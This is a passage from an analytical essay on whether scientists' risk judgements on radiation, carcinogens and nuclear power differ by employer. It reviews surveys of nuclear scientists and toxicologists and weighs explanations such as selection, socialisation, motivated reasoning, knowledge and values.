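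Together, the measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in precautionary shifts. Barke and colleagues argue from this that scientists' values have a limited influence on their advice, even on a subject as contentious as radiation. That is plausible, but the other 83% isn't necessarily scientific judgement. Some of it must be noise, since a question with three options measures views on radiation only crudely, and some may reflect values that the questionnaire missed.

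### Why these groups can't stand in for industry and academia

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues chose the two groups expecting them to disagree. They took UCS members to represent scientists critical of nuclear weapons technology, and laboratory staff to represent its supporters. This choice is reasonable for mapping the range of scientific opinion, but it makes the gap between the groups a poor guide to how much scientists' views ordinarily differ by affiliation.

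The gap was large on other questions too. The 1994 report combines eight questions into an index, from 0 to 10, of the risks of managing nuclear weapons. Laboratory scientists averaged 2.9 points lower than UCS members, or about one and a half standard deviations. The general public averaged only 0.3 points higher than UCS members, so UCS members were much closer to the public than to the laboratory scientists, even though both groups had scientific training.

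The groups also drew different conclusions from the same safety record. The researchers asked whether the rarity of serious accidents in US nuclear energy was a strong argument that the technology is safe. On a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), UCS members averaged 2.9 and laboratory scientists 5.0. Neither average is obviously a mistake, since someone who worries about a rare catastrophe can reasonably give little weight to a few decades without one. The groups would probably still disagree even if they accepted all the same accident statistics.

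The UCS is also an odd counterpart to a laboratory, because it didn't employ the people in the sample. Only 34% of the UCS respondents worked at a university, while 18% were in private practice or consulting, 12% worked for industrial firms, and 5% worked at federally funded research centres, the category that most laboratory staff chose for themselves. The study thus compares laboratory employees with members of an advocacy group. A typical university physicist who belonged to no advocacy group would have been in neither sample, and the views of such physicists could lie anywhere between the two averages or outside them.

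Barke and colleagues acknowledge that both groups are also self-selected, and list peer influence and organisational interests as other possible causes of differences between such groups. Silva and colleagues describe their work in the abstract as an experiment in a mail survey. The work offers no experimental evidence on the effect of belonging to either group, because nobody assigned the scientists to a laboratory or to the UCS.

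UCS members reported their employers, so the researchers could have compared members at universities with members in industry. This might have been a better comparison, because all of them had joined the same advocacy group. The published models control for age, sex and field, but not for employer within the UCS sample.

Some evidence suggests the split extends beyond these two groups. In *Radiobiological Hormesis, Methodological Value Judgments, and Metascience*, Shrader-Frechette (2001) writes that military and industrial scientists tend to accept that low doses are harmless or even beneficial, while medical and environmental scientists tend to reject this. Her categories again mix employer with field. In *The Precautionary Principle in Context*, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2007) later studied how US and European scientists move from scientific belief to policy advice, and added climate change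 as a second subject.

### The BEIR VII committee

In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the risks of low-dose radiation. The Academy had been reviewing the subject since 1972 through a series of committees on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR), and it formed the seventh, BEIR VII, for this reassessment. According to Barke and colleagues, citing a 2002 article by LeRoy Moore, critics of nuclear programmes accused the Academy of filling the new committee with people who wanted to relax safety standards. They also complained that the public had too little chance to comment and that nominees had not disclosed conflicts of interest. The Academy made several modest changes to the membership before the work began.

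Participants in the wider dispute also used affiliation as an argument. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection specialists, said that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model overestimated risks. Some supporters of stricter limits dismissed the Society as "a labor union for the nuclear industry".

In its 2005 report, the committee concluded that the accumulated evidence, though still uncertain, had strengthened the case for the LNT model. A committee packed with people who wanted weaker standards would probably not have reached that conclusion. The critics may still have been right about the original nominees, since the membership had changed and nobody knows what the original nominees would have concluded. The report was only a partial victory for the critics, because many of them thought that the LNT model understated the danger.

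In the survey, only 12% of the laboratory scientists and 21% of the UCS members had picked the LNT model as most likely. If the committee was right, most of those in each group who gave an opinion had underestimated the risk of low doses, and the laboratory scientists had done so more often. But both groups had answered over a decade earlier, with less evidence, and the committee did not claim to have settled the matter.

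Scientists still debate the LNT model. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national rules, continues to assume it, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found good justification for a model without a threshold. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* describes some critics who argue for a supralinear curve and others who argue for a threshold or even a health benefit at low doses. It also cites researchers who argue that any threshold could be no higher than a few tens of milligray (a few hundredths of a sievert for X-rays and gamma rays), well below the 0.1 Sv in the worked example above.

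Most of the main studies of exposed people support the LNT model to some degree. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* reports a 2018 tally of these studies, in which 17% gave the model strong support, 21% moderate and 31% weak to moderate. Another 14% were inconclusive, and 17% gave it no support. The same review gives a reason to doubt that the supralinear model applies broadly to radiation, which is that cells can repair much of the damage from low doses.

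The regulatory debate over the LNT model in the United States has moved faster than the science. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, to reconsider its reliance on the model and set a deadline of November 2026 for final rules. Even if the Commission decided that a threshold was more likely, it would still have to decide whether to base its limits on one. In the 1993–94 survey, a quarter of all respondents believed in a threshold but still recommended the LNT model.

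## Toxicologists and occupational health scientists by employer

Scientists dispute safe doses for cancer-causing chemicals as well as for radiation, and their answers on chemicals also varied by type of employer. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, conducted 136 in-person interviews with occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who monitor and control workplace hazards. They worked for companies, universities and government agencies around New York and Cincinnati and in North Carolina.

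Lynn got the idea from a dispute over general rules that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed in the late 1970s for identifying and regulating carcinogens. Most of the argument looked scientific, but Lynn suspected that people's views on regulation influenced which scientific assumptions they accepted, and that those views were related to where they worked.

### Lynn's interviews

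Scientists usually estimate a chemical's cancer risk from animals given large doses, so they have to make assumptions about its effects in people and at lower doses. According to Lynn, the National Academy of Sciences identified close to fifty points in a risk assessment where scientists must choose between plausible options. She asked her interviewees about two of them.

Among industry scientists, 27% agreed that a substance that has conclusively caused tumours in animals should be considered a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans, compared with 52% of university scientists and 69% of government scientists. A majority of university scientists and 80% of industry scientists agreed that carcinogens have thresholds, but only 37% of government scientists did. On both questions, industry scientists were the most likely to choose the assumption that makes a chemical look safer.

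These are large differences. With about 45 people in each group, chance could move the 42-point gap between industry and government on animal tumours by about 20 points either way, but a substantial gap would remain. Employment also still mattered after Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background. One weakness is that she drew company physicians from a professional association's membership list but got the names of academic physicians from their department heads, who may have suggested people who thought as they did.

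The question about animal tumours, unlike the radiation survey, didn't separate belief from precaution. A government scientist could have agreed that a substance "should be considered" a carcinogen as a precaution, while sharing an industry colleague's doubts about the evidence from rats. The threshold question treated all carcinogens alike. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues later asked British toxicologists about two types separately (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). They found that 76% believed in a threshold for carcinogens that don't damage DNA directly, but only 32% did for those that do. Some of Lynn's respondents may therefore have given opposite answers because they were thinking of different chemicals.

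Belief in thresholds was associated with politics as well as employer. Among the people whose belief and 1980 presidential vote Lynn reports, 31 of the 39 Reagan voters believed in thresholds, compared with 18 of the 36 Carter voters. Most industry scientists (74%) had voted for Reagan, and Lynn doesn't list politics among the controls. If, hypothetically, 30% of government scientists had also voted for him, politics could account for about 13 points of the 43-point gap between industry and government scientists in belief in thresholds. The true figure would probably be lower, because some of the difference between Reagan and Carter voters must reflect where they worked.

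Lynn concludes that when the science is uncertain, the policy implications of an assumption influence whether scientists choose it, consciously or not. That may be right, but her data would look much the same if scientists' technical judgments influenced their policy views instead. A scientist who doubts animal studies for technical reasons could easily come to think that regulators overreact.

Industry scientists had doubts about the evidence but were not hostile to regulation. Two-thirds wanted no change to the rules protecting employees from risks such as cancer, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if it raised prices. But 80% of government scientists wanted stricter rules to protect employees.

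### Toxicologists in the United States, Canada and Britain

For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) compared toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things, with the public. In 1988, 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, completed the same questionnaire. The researchers mainly wanted to compare the two groups, and they spent almost a year writing questions that laypeople could answer and toxicologists would not find simplistic. For one question, respondents read about birth defects in a region where farmers had used pesticides and judged whether the pesticides were the cause. For another, they said whether a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about.

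Two statements about animal studies were the most useful for comparing employers. The first was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The second was that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be "reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans.

The same researchers later put both statements to toxicologists in Canada and Britain. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a 1993 survey of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, to which 150 of 490 members replied. In 1994, 312 of the 857 members of the British Toxicology Society completed a questionnaire. The table gives the percentages who agreed.

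| Statement | Survey | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | United States, 1988 | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| | Canada, 1993 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| | Britain, 1994 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions in general | Canada, 1993 | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| | Britain, 1994 | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept the cancer statement in all three countries. The gap between industry and academia was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The groups were small, so the margins of error are about 17, 20 and 13 points respectively, assuming the US respondents were evenly divided among the three kinds of employer. The Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance, and so could the apparent decline across the three surveys. The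 best single estimate is probably the combined gap of about 16 points, with a margin of error of about 9, though only about a third of the Canadian and British members replied, and they may not have been typical.

The position of government scientists was less consistent. Lynn had found that they were the most cautious group, but in Canada and Britain they accepted the cancer statement slightly less often than academics did. In Britain, academics also rated several hazards, including nuclear waste, outdoor air pollution and pesticides in food, as riskier than government toxicologists did.

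### Whether to call it a bias

In a shorter account of the US survey, also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, Nancy Neil (who had earlier published as Nancy Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic call the difference between industry and other toxicologists an "affiliation bias". In ordinary use, a bias is an error, but the survey can't show which group was wrong. The British report uses the term "affiliation effect" instead, which doesn't imply error but suggests that employers caused the difference. The surveys can't show that either.

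The best argument for the word "bias" is that industry toxicologists' doubts were selective. In Canada, they trusted animal tests in general about as much as everyone else. When the test was said to have found cancer, agreement was 26 points lower among industry toxicologists, compared with 13 points lower among academics and 12 among government toxicologists. In Britain, it was 22 points lower in industry and 15 in government, but 2 points higher in academia. Trusting a method until it produces bad news about an employer's products seems to be a double standard.

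However, toxicologists have a respectable scientific reason to doubt positive cancer results in particular. The very high doses used in animal cancer studies can damage tissue and so cause tumours that would never appear at lower doses. In the British survey, 86% of toxicologists agreed that carcinogenicity studies in animals overestimate human risk for this sort of reason. Someone who believes this can trust animal tests in general and still doubt a positive cancer result without being inconsistent. Industry toxicologists might also have given this objection more weight because they had seen more such cases at work.

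Other groups show selective trust too. British men were more likely than women to trust animal tests in general but less likely to accept the cancer statement, the same reversal seen between industry and academia. Industry also had a larger share of men, so the two patterns may partly have the same cause. The Canadian public showed the opposite selectivity: 60% accepted the general statement and 82% accepted the cancer statement. Few members of the public can have had a financial reason to believe that chemicals cause cancer.

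Commercial interest alone also does not explain the British ratings of particular hazards well. Academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate each of six hazards as a moderate or high risk: prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. A drug company employee has an obvious interest in thinking that drugs are safe, but not in thinking that suntanning is. Academics may have worried more about health risks in general, or used the higher end of the scale more freely.

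Toxicologists with different employers also did different work. In Canada, academics spent more time on research and had less experience with risk assessment, while industry toxicologists did more product testing and worked more with human subjects. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group. If women were, hypothetically, 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept the cancer statement, that would account for 3 points of the 10-point gap between academia and industry. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these influences would take research designed for the purpose.

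### How much toxicologists disagree anyway

A toxicologist's employer is often a poor guide to their views. In Lynn's study, guessing each person's answer about animal tumours from their employer alone would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with about half the time without that information. In the British survey, knowing the employer would not have improved guesses about the cancer statement. Most toxicologists in every group did not agree with it, so the best guess was the same for everyone and would have been right about 65% of the time.

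Toxicologists disagreed even when they saw the same data. In Canada and Britain, the researchers showed them a summary of four studies of bromoethane, a chemical used to make other chemicals, in male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats. The researchers called it "Chemical B". Respondents used definitions printed in the questionnaire to classify the evidence of cancer in each study as clear, some, equivocal, none or inadequate. An expert panel at the US National Toxicology Program had already classified the same four studies.

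Only eight people in each country matched the panel's majority on all four, 6% of those who answered in Canada and 3% in Britain. The panel could be wrong, and it may have had more information than a one-page summary. Still, the answers varied widely. In Canada, 56% of respondents matched the panel on female mice but only 22% on male rats.

The questionnaire also described a rubber additive that contaminates the teats of babies' bottles. There was some evidence that it caused cancer in rats but little that it did in mice. In Canada, 49% of toxicologists thought its presence in teats was unacceptable, 25% thought it acceptable and 27% had no opinion. In Britain, 67% thought it unacceptable. Differences between employers could explain this much disagreement on their own only if each of the three employer groups was almost unanimous and opposed to the others, and on the cancer statement they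 were far from that.

Several other characteristics mattered about as much as employer did, or more:

- **Country.** Overall, 51% of Canadian toxicologists accepted the cancer statement, but only 35% of British ones did. This 16-point difference is as large as the combined estimate for industry and academia.
- **Age.** In Lynn's study, older academics were more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds. She suggests that they had entered the field when workplace exposures were far higher, and so thought that regulators had become overprotective.
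- **Sex.** Women rated most hazards as riskier than men did in both Canada and Britain.
- **Profession.** Krewski, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada*, compared 50 toxicologists with 75 physicians in 2004. Physicians saw more risk in pesticides and genetically modified food, while toxicologists saw more in vaccines, medical X-rays and blood transfusions.

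The physicians saw less risk than the toxicologists in the treatments that physicians use. Physicians may know more about how safe these treatments are, or they may find it uncomfortable to think of their own work as dangerous. The same explanations could apply to industry toxicologists' lower ratings of chemicals. The differences between physicians and toxicologists were modest, at 0.4 points or less for genetically modified food, vaccines and X-rays on a scale from 1 to 4. The 2004 survey also found no significant difference between men and women in ratings of the 30 hazards, so even the difference by sex does not appear in every survey.

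### Why the mix of employers matters in a survey of experts

George Mason University's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) reports the answers of 937 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Of these, 55% considered pesticides a significant health risk, compared with 33% for food additives and 26% for cosmetics. Among those who rated each organisation, 96% said Greenpeace overstates chemical risks, and 57% said the American Chemistry Council, which represents the chemical industry, understates them. The report gives no results by employer, so the disagreement over pesticides could be mostly between toxicologists with different employers or mostly among those with the same employer.

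A smaller survey, George Mason University's *Expert Opinion on Regulatory Risk Assessment* (2013), covers 186 specialists in risk assessment. Three industry associations, including the American Chemistry Council, funded it. Industry scientists made up 31% of the sample, consultants 30%, government scientists 25%, and people in academia or non-profit organisations 13%, but the survey doesn't break down opinions by employer. Overall, 88% favoured threshold models for substances that cause cancer in animals at high doses without causing mutations.

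The mix of employers could have influenced results like this, and the 1988 US survey gives an idea of how much. If consultants answered as industry toxicologists did in that survey, and everyone else answered as their own group did, 33% of a sample with the 2013 mix of employers would accept the cancer statement. If academia and industry (with its consultants) swapped shares, the figure would be 46%, though both samples would consist of experts answering honestly. Surveys of experts should therefore publish their results by employer. The example doesn't show that the 88% figure is too high, since support for thresholds in these cases was already widespread in the British survey.

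### Low-dose benefits and behavioural tests

Employer has mattered less in at least one dispute with commercial implications, the one over hormesis. Hormesis is a pattern in which a low dose of a substance has the opposite effect to a high dose, so that a poison might be beneficial in small amounts. If regulators accepted it as the normal pattern, they might relax some limits on chemicals, so one would expect industry scientists to favor the idea. Jones (2010), in *What Toxicologists and Risk Assessors Think About Hormesis*, surveyed 1,463 members of the Society of Toxicology and the Society for Risk Analysis. Half thought there was enough evidence that hormesis occurs across a wide range of species and effects.

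Jones found that employment had little influence on opinion, except in government and at pharmaceutical companies. Political, economic and social views also had little influence, in contrast to Lynn's findings about thresholds. Laboratory experience mattered more. Of the respondents who said they commonly observed hormesis in their own studies, 79% thought it was widespread.

This is only a partial counterexample. Two important kinds of employer were exceptions, and the response rate was 17%, so people already interested in hormesis may have been more likely to reply. Scientists who expect hormesis may also be more likely to look for it and to see it in ambiguous data, so their experience is not entirely neutral. Even so, the result is evidence that scientists' views on low doses do not always match their employers' interests.

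A recent survey found much larger differences. The University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025) describes the views of 166 scientists in 27 countries on whether pollution changes the behaviour of animals and people. Almost all (97%) agreed that contaminants can affect wildlife behaviour. But 80% of academics and 91% of government scientists thought regulators should consider behavioural tests when assessing a chemical's safety, compared with 30% of industry scientists.

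Most industry scientists must have agreed that contaminants can affect wildlife behaviour. Only 3% of the 166 respondents, or five people, dissented, and about 45 respondents worked in industry or consultancy. Even if all five dissenters were in that group, nearly 90% of it would still have agreed. We can't infer the same about effects on human behaviour, because 84% of the whole sample agreed, and the remaining 16%, about 27 people, could include most of the industry group.

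Besides regulation, the groups disagreed about a factual question, whether behavioural experiments are reliable. Only 30% of industry scientists thought they were, compared with 76% of academics and 68% of government scientists. Someone who thinks a test is unreliable has a good reason not to want regulators to use it, whatever it would cost. The groups did agree that chemicals "can" affect behaviour, but that is a weak claim, which a single convincing case would establish.

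Alex Ford, who led the research, worries that companies fear higher costs and discovering effects "they'd rather not have to address". That is plausible, but academics also have a stake. The survey covered environmental toxicologists and behavioural ecologists, and many of the academics presumably run behavioural experiments. Official testing requirements would make their methods more important and might bring them funding. The groups may also have meant different things by "reliable". An academic might mean that an experiment can detect a real effect, while a company scientist might mean that any competent laboratory would get the same result.

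A further comparison within industry would help test whether unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism about behavioural tests. The pharmaceutical industry already uses these tests extensively to develop drugs. If unfamiliarity is the main reason, drug company scientists who run the tests should trust them nearly as much as academics do. If they trust the tests for drugs but not for pollutants, commercial interest would be a more likely explanation, though they could also reasonably point out that doses are known in a drug trial but not in a polluted river.

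## Why employer and risk judgement might go together

Commercial interest and unfamiliarity are only two of the reasons why scientists with different employers might judge a risk differently. The surveys of nuclear scientists and toxicologists fit at least five explanations:

- **Selection.** People who already see less risk are likelier to take or keep a job in the field.
- **Socialisation.** People's beliefs move toward those of their colleagues after they join.
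- **Motivated reasoning.** People whose pay or career depends on a technology weigh the evidence so as to conclude that it is safe.
- **Better knowledge.** People who work with a hazard learn facts about it and its safeguards that outsiders don't know.
- **Prior values.** A person's political or moral outlook influences both which job they take and how dangerous the technology seems to them.

Little research compares these explanations directly. Hochschild and Sen (2015), in *Technology Optimism or Pessimism about Genomic Science*, interviewed scientific and medical elites and found a wide range of views on genomics. They call the reasons for experts' optimism or pessimism about science "poorly understood".

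Selection and prior values are easy to confuse because both operate before a person starts work. A physicist might turn down a job at a nuclear waste site for either reason. With selection, she turns it down because she thinks the waste is dangerous, and good evidence that it is safe might change her mind about the job. With prior values, she dislikes the weapons programme that produced the waste, and this dislike also makes her suspicious of the waste. Evidence of safety might then lower her risk estimate, but she still wouldn't want the job.

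Motivated reasoning is also different from dishonesty, because an engineer who reasons this way believes the answer she gives. A dishonest engineer might privately think the risk is high but report a low figure because her manager may see it. Surveys can reduce such misreporting by guaranteeing anonymity, but they can't eliminate it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in when they expect a gap to appear and whether they expect it to last.

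| Explanation | New recruits | Long-serving staff | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already see less risk than equally qualified people who go elsewhere | Keep the views they arrived with, though the average falls if worried colleagues quit | Saw more risk than their colleagues before leaving, and don't change afterwards |
| Socialisation | Resemble outsiders at first | See less risk the longer they stay, especially if their close colleagues agree with each other | Move gradually toward the views of their new colleagues |
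| Motivated reasoning | See less risk soon after accepting the job, before learning much | See less risk the more they have at stake, whatever their length of service | See more risk once the stake ends, unless they keep shares or a reputation to protect |
| Better knowledge | Resemble outsiders until they learn about the hazard | Differ from outsiders mainly on the hazards they know well, in whichever direction the facts point | Keep their views, because they keep what they learned |
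| Prior values | Already differ, including on unrelated moral and political questions | Don't change | Don't change |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A company could attract engineers who are already relaxed about its technology and then make them more so.

Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff can easily give a misleading picture of socialisation. Suppose a company hires 90 engineers, of whom 30 rate a risk at 2, 30 at 4 and 30 at 6. The average rating is 4.0. Over the next ten years, 20 of the engineers who chose 6 resign and everyone else stays, so the average falls to 3.4. A survey comparing these veterans with a similar group of new recruits would find that the veterans saw less risk, although nobody had changed their mind.

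People who leave a company are more informative than people who join one. Socialisation, motivated reasoning and better knowledge can all explain why an engineer's risk estimate falls after she joins, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when she leaves. If her estimate rises within weeks of her selling her shares, motivated reasoning is the most natural explanation, because she hasn't forgotten what she knew about the equipment. The best people to study would be those who left for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a spouse's new job. Someone who resigns after a frightening accident has lost her salary but also gained new evidence about the risk, and either could change her estimate.

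### How selection alone can produce a large gap

A simple model shows that people's prior views could account for a large difference between employers, even if no employer changed anyone's mind.

Suppose each engineer in a population estimates the probability p that a technology will cause a serious accident. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it is easier to work with the log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A probability of 10% has log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Let the engineers' log-odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ = −2.20 and standard deviation σ = 1.5. About two-thirds of the engineers then give estimates between 2% and 33%.

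Now let every engineer below the midpoint take a job in the industry, while everyone above it works elsewhere. To find the insiders' average, we need the mean of a normal distribution after cutting off everything above some value c:

mean below c = μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under it that lies below z. The cut is at the midpoint, so c = μ and z = 0. Since φ(0) is 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5, their ratio is 0.798. The insiders' mean is therefore 1.5 × 0.798 = 1.20 below the overall mean, and by symmetry the outsiders' mean is 1.20 above it.

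- **Insiders:** −2.20 − 1.20 = −3.40, which converts back to 1/(1 + e^3.40), or about 3%.
- **Outsiders:** −2.20 + 1.20 = −1.00, which converts back to 1/(1 + e^1.00), or about 27%.

The outsiders' figure is more than eight times the insiders' figure, and nobody changed their mind. (Averaging the engineers' probabilities directly, instead of their log-odds, gives about 4% and 29%.)

Real job markets don't sort people this neatly, since people also choose jobs for pay or location. Suppose three-quarters of the engineers in the lower half and a quarter of those in the upper half join the industry. Each group's average is then half as far from the overall mean, at about 6% for insiders and 17% for outsiders. The outsiders' average estimate is still nearly three times as high.

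Selection requires initial disagreement. If the standard deviation had been 0.5 instead of 1.5, even perfect sorting would have produced averages of only 7% and 14%. Selection should therefore matter most for hazards on which equally qualified people initially disagree widely, which are often those with the least evidence.

Some evidence suggests that people's views of risk differ before they become experts. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, Sjöberg (1992) suggests that experts may form their view of a risk first and choose their field partly because of it. He cites a study in which he and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg questioned Swedish students aged 18 and 19. Those in programmes leading to university science and technology were much less concerned about nuclear risks than other students. The differences between programmes were even larger than those between the sexes.

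These students had no jobs in the nuclear industry, so neither a salary nor colleagues there could have influenced them. But they had presumably already studied more physics than the others, and they may have picked up views from their teachers and classmates. The result also can't separate selection from prior values, because a student who admires technology might both choose engineering and trust reactors. And because it concerns the choice of a field, it may not explain differences between employers. Nuclear engineers who join utilities and those who join universities may have been equally relaxed about reactors at 18.

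### Whether values account for the difference

If prior values explain an affiliation difference, the difference should mostly disappear among people who share the same values. The political scientists Rothman and Lichter (1987) gave the best-known version of this explanation for nuclear power in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*. They proposed that some elite groups' growing concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. On this view, an activist who attacks reactors is also attacking the corporations that build them.

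Charles Helm was sceptical of this argument in *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (1988), an exchange that includes a reply from Rothman and Lichter. One difficulty is that the relationship could run the other way. Someone who becomes convinced that a company has hidden the dangers of its reactors has a reason to think worse of corporations.

An earlier survey from the same project suggests how opinion varied by organisation. In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, Cohen and Lichter reported how 274 people who influenced US nuclear policy in 1980 answered when asked whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable given its benefits.

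| Group | Share who thought the risks unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups | All |
| Government regulators outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 3 in 8 |
| Congress | 1 in 4 |
| Energy scientists (from a separate survey of 279) | 1 in 5 |
| Outside experts | 1 in 8 |
| Nuclear industry, financiers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Almost none |

The industry was at one end of the range, as commercial interest would predict. But almost no officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the risks either, even though their income didn't come from selling reactors. Cohen and Lichter mention that the Commission may have been an example of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to protect the industry it regulates. They also point out that outside experts shared many of the Commission's views. However, some of those experts had a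 stake of their own, because they worked at national laboratories or at firms that served the nuclear industry.

Large shares of the activists rated almost every problem with nuclear power as very serious. For accidental releases of radioactivity, the figure was 83%, compared with at most 15% in any other group. Cohen and Lichter suggest that the activists' assessments of particular problems may have resulted from their opposition to nuclear power rather than caused it. That may be true, but executives who already support nuclear power can just as easily play down every problem on a list.

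This survey isn't a good test of the values explanation for scientists. It included only 12 activists, all leaders of organisations that opposed or criticised nuclear power. The scientists in Rothman and Lichter's polls also favoured nuclear power much more than the activists did. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, they reported that leading scientists and engineers endorsed the safety of US plants by about 6 to 1. A theory of why activists oppose nuclear power doesn't necessarily explain why a scientist at a university sees more risk than one at a federal laboratory.

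Plutzer, Maney and O'Connor (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, tested the role of ideology more directly by surveying random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers by telephone. According to them, Rothman and Lichter's theory implies that journalists should be the most sceptical about safety, because they are especially liberal, while scientists should be free of ideological bias. But ideology influenced assessments of safety in all three groups. A small effect of profession remained after the researchers controlled for ideology and other characteristics.

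This supports part of the values explanation. Scientists' views of a technology's safety vary with their politics, so a laboratory that attracts conservatives could easily end up with staff who are unusually relaxed about risk. But ideology didn't account for the whole difference between professions. Plutzer and colleagues list socialisation, self-selection and more specific beliefs as alternative explanations. They also compared professions, not employers, and a gap between scientists and journalists could have different causes from a gap between scientists at two employers.

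A small difference would also remain after adjustment if values explained everything but the survey measured them imperfectly. Suppose two groups of scientists differ by one point on a scale of political outlook, each point goes with half a point of perceived risk, and employers have no effect. Outlook then accounts for the entire gap of 0.5. But if 30% of the variation in people's answers about their outlook is noise, a regression will estimate the effect of each point as 0.35 instead of 0.5. Adjusting for outlook will remove 0.35 of the gap, and the other 0.15 will look like an effect of the employer.

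Questions about left-right politics may also miss the values that matter. In the 1990 survey, scientists with different employers disagreed about imposing risks on people without their consent, and people with the same politics can easily disagree about that.

### What nuclear plant employees know and what they fear

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* describes a survey that asked 428 employees of a nuclear plant the same questions earlier surveys had asked laypeople. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer, and a serious accident as less likely, than the public did. Many people in the nuclear industry would probably say that they worry less because they know more, but all five explanations could account for the difference, since the employees had chosen the job, drew a salary from it and worked alongside others who had done the same.

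Comparing employees with each other is more informative. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1991), in *Knowledge and Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Employees*, questioned 236 people from ten job groups at two Swedish plants. On the whole, employees judged the radiation risks of their jobs to be about average compared with other risks, but those who knew less about radiation and its dangers saw larger risks. General anxiety did not correlate with perceived risk, so the link between knowing less and seeing larger risks can't be due to anxious people worrying more and learning less.

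Views on safety also varied by job. Most employees were satisfied with safety at work, but there were exceptions, especially among temporary workers hired by outside contractors. Knowledge, motivated reasoning and socialisation could each explain this, because temporary workers may have less training than permanent staff, have less to lose if the plant closes, and have less time to absorb their colleagues' views. Their work may also expose them to more radiation, which could explain their dissatisfaction too.

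It is similarly unclear whether knowledge itself affects perceived risk. Employees who know more about radiation may also be more senior, and people who feel safe may find reassuring facts easier to remember. Some of the variation in ratings also reflected how employees defined "risk", with those who emphasised consequences giving higher ratings.

The employees' answers also concerned danger to themselves. A control-room operator can think her own radiation dose is trivial and still worry about an accident harming the nearby town. When Sjöberg divided 395 people at random into groups and asked about risks to different people, participants rated the risks to themselves far lower than the risks to others. The Swedish plant study is therefore good evidence about how employees see their working conditions, but weaker evidence about how they judge the safety of nuclear power.

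Knowledge also seems too weakly related to perceived risk to explain the largest gaps. Sjöberg reports that in the general population, people who know more about a hazard see less risk, but that the correlation is only about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation. If nuclear employees scored two standard deviations higher than other people on a test of knowledge, they would see only 0.4 standard deviations less risk at that rate. The gap between laboratory scientists and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists on the nuclear weapons index was about one and a half standard deviations.

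This estimate is very rough, because a short quiz about radiation measures little of what a reactor engineer knows, and detailed knowledge of a cooling system might matter much more than general knowledge. Sjöberg notes that the weak correlation within the public doesn't rule out a clear one between experts and the public. But anyone who attributes a large gap to knowledge should be able to say which facts the insiders know, and to show that outsiders see less risk once they learn them.

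Knowledge and socialisation are hard to tell apart because people learn from their colleagues. Sjöberg describes a study in which several teams of experts estimated the probability of a failure in a nuclear plant. Their initial estimates differed by a factor of up to 50, but converged after the teams saw each other's estimates and analyses. The experts may have learned from the other teams' analyses, or they may have simply conformed to the other teams' numbers. An engineer who joins a company where everyone puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 might come to agree for either reason, or both.

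Attitudes to the company may matter as well. *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995) covers 428 nuclear plant workers. Those who trusted top management more also thought nuclear power was safer and were more accepting of the organisation's goals and values. This fits socialisation, but workers who think their plant is unsafe also have good reason to distrust the people who run it.

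### The shuttle estimates

Before the loss of Challenger, NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while its management put it at 1 in 100,000. This suggests that employer alone doesn't determine how people see a risk, since colleagues in the same organisation would then roughly agree.

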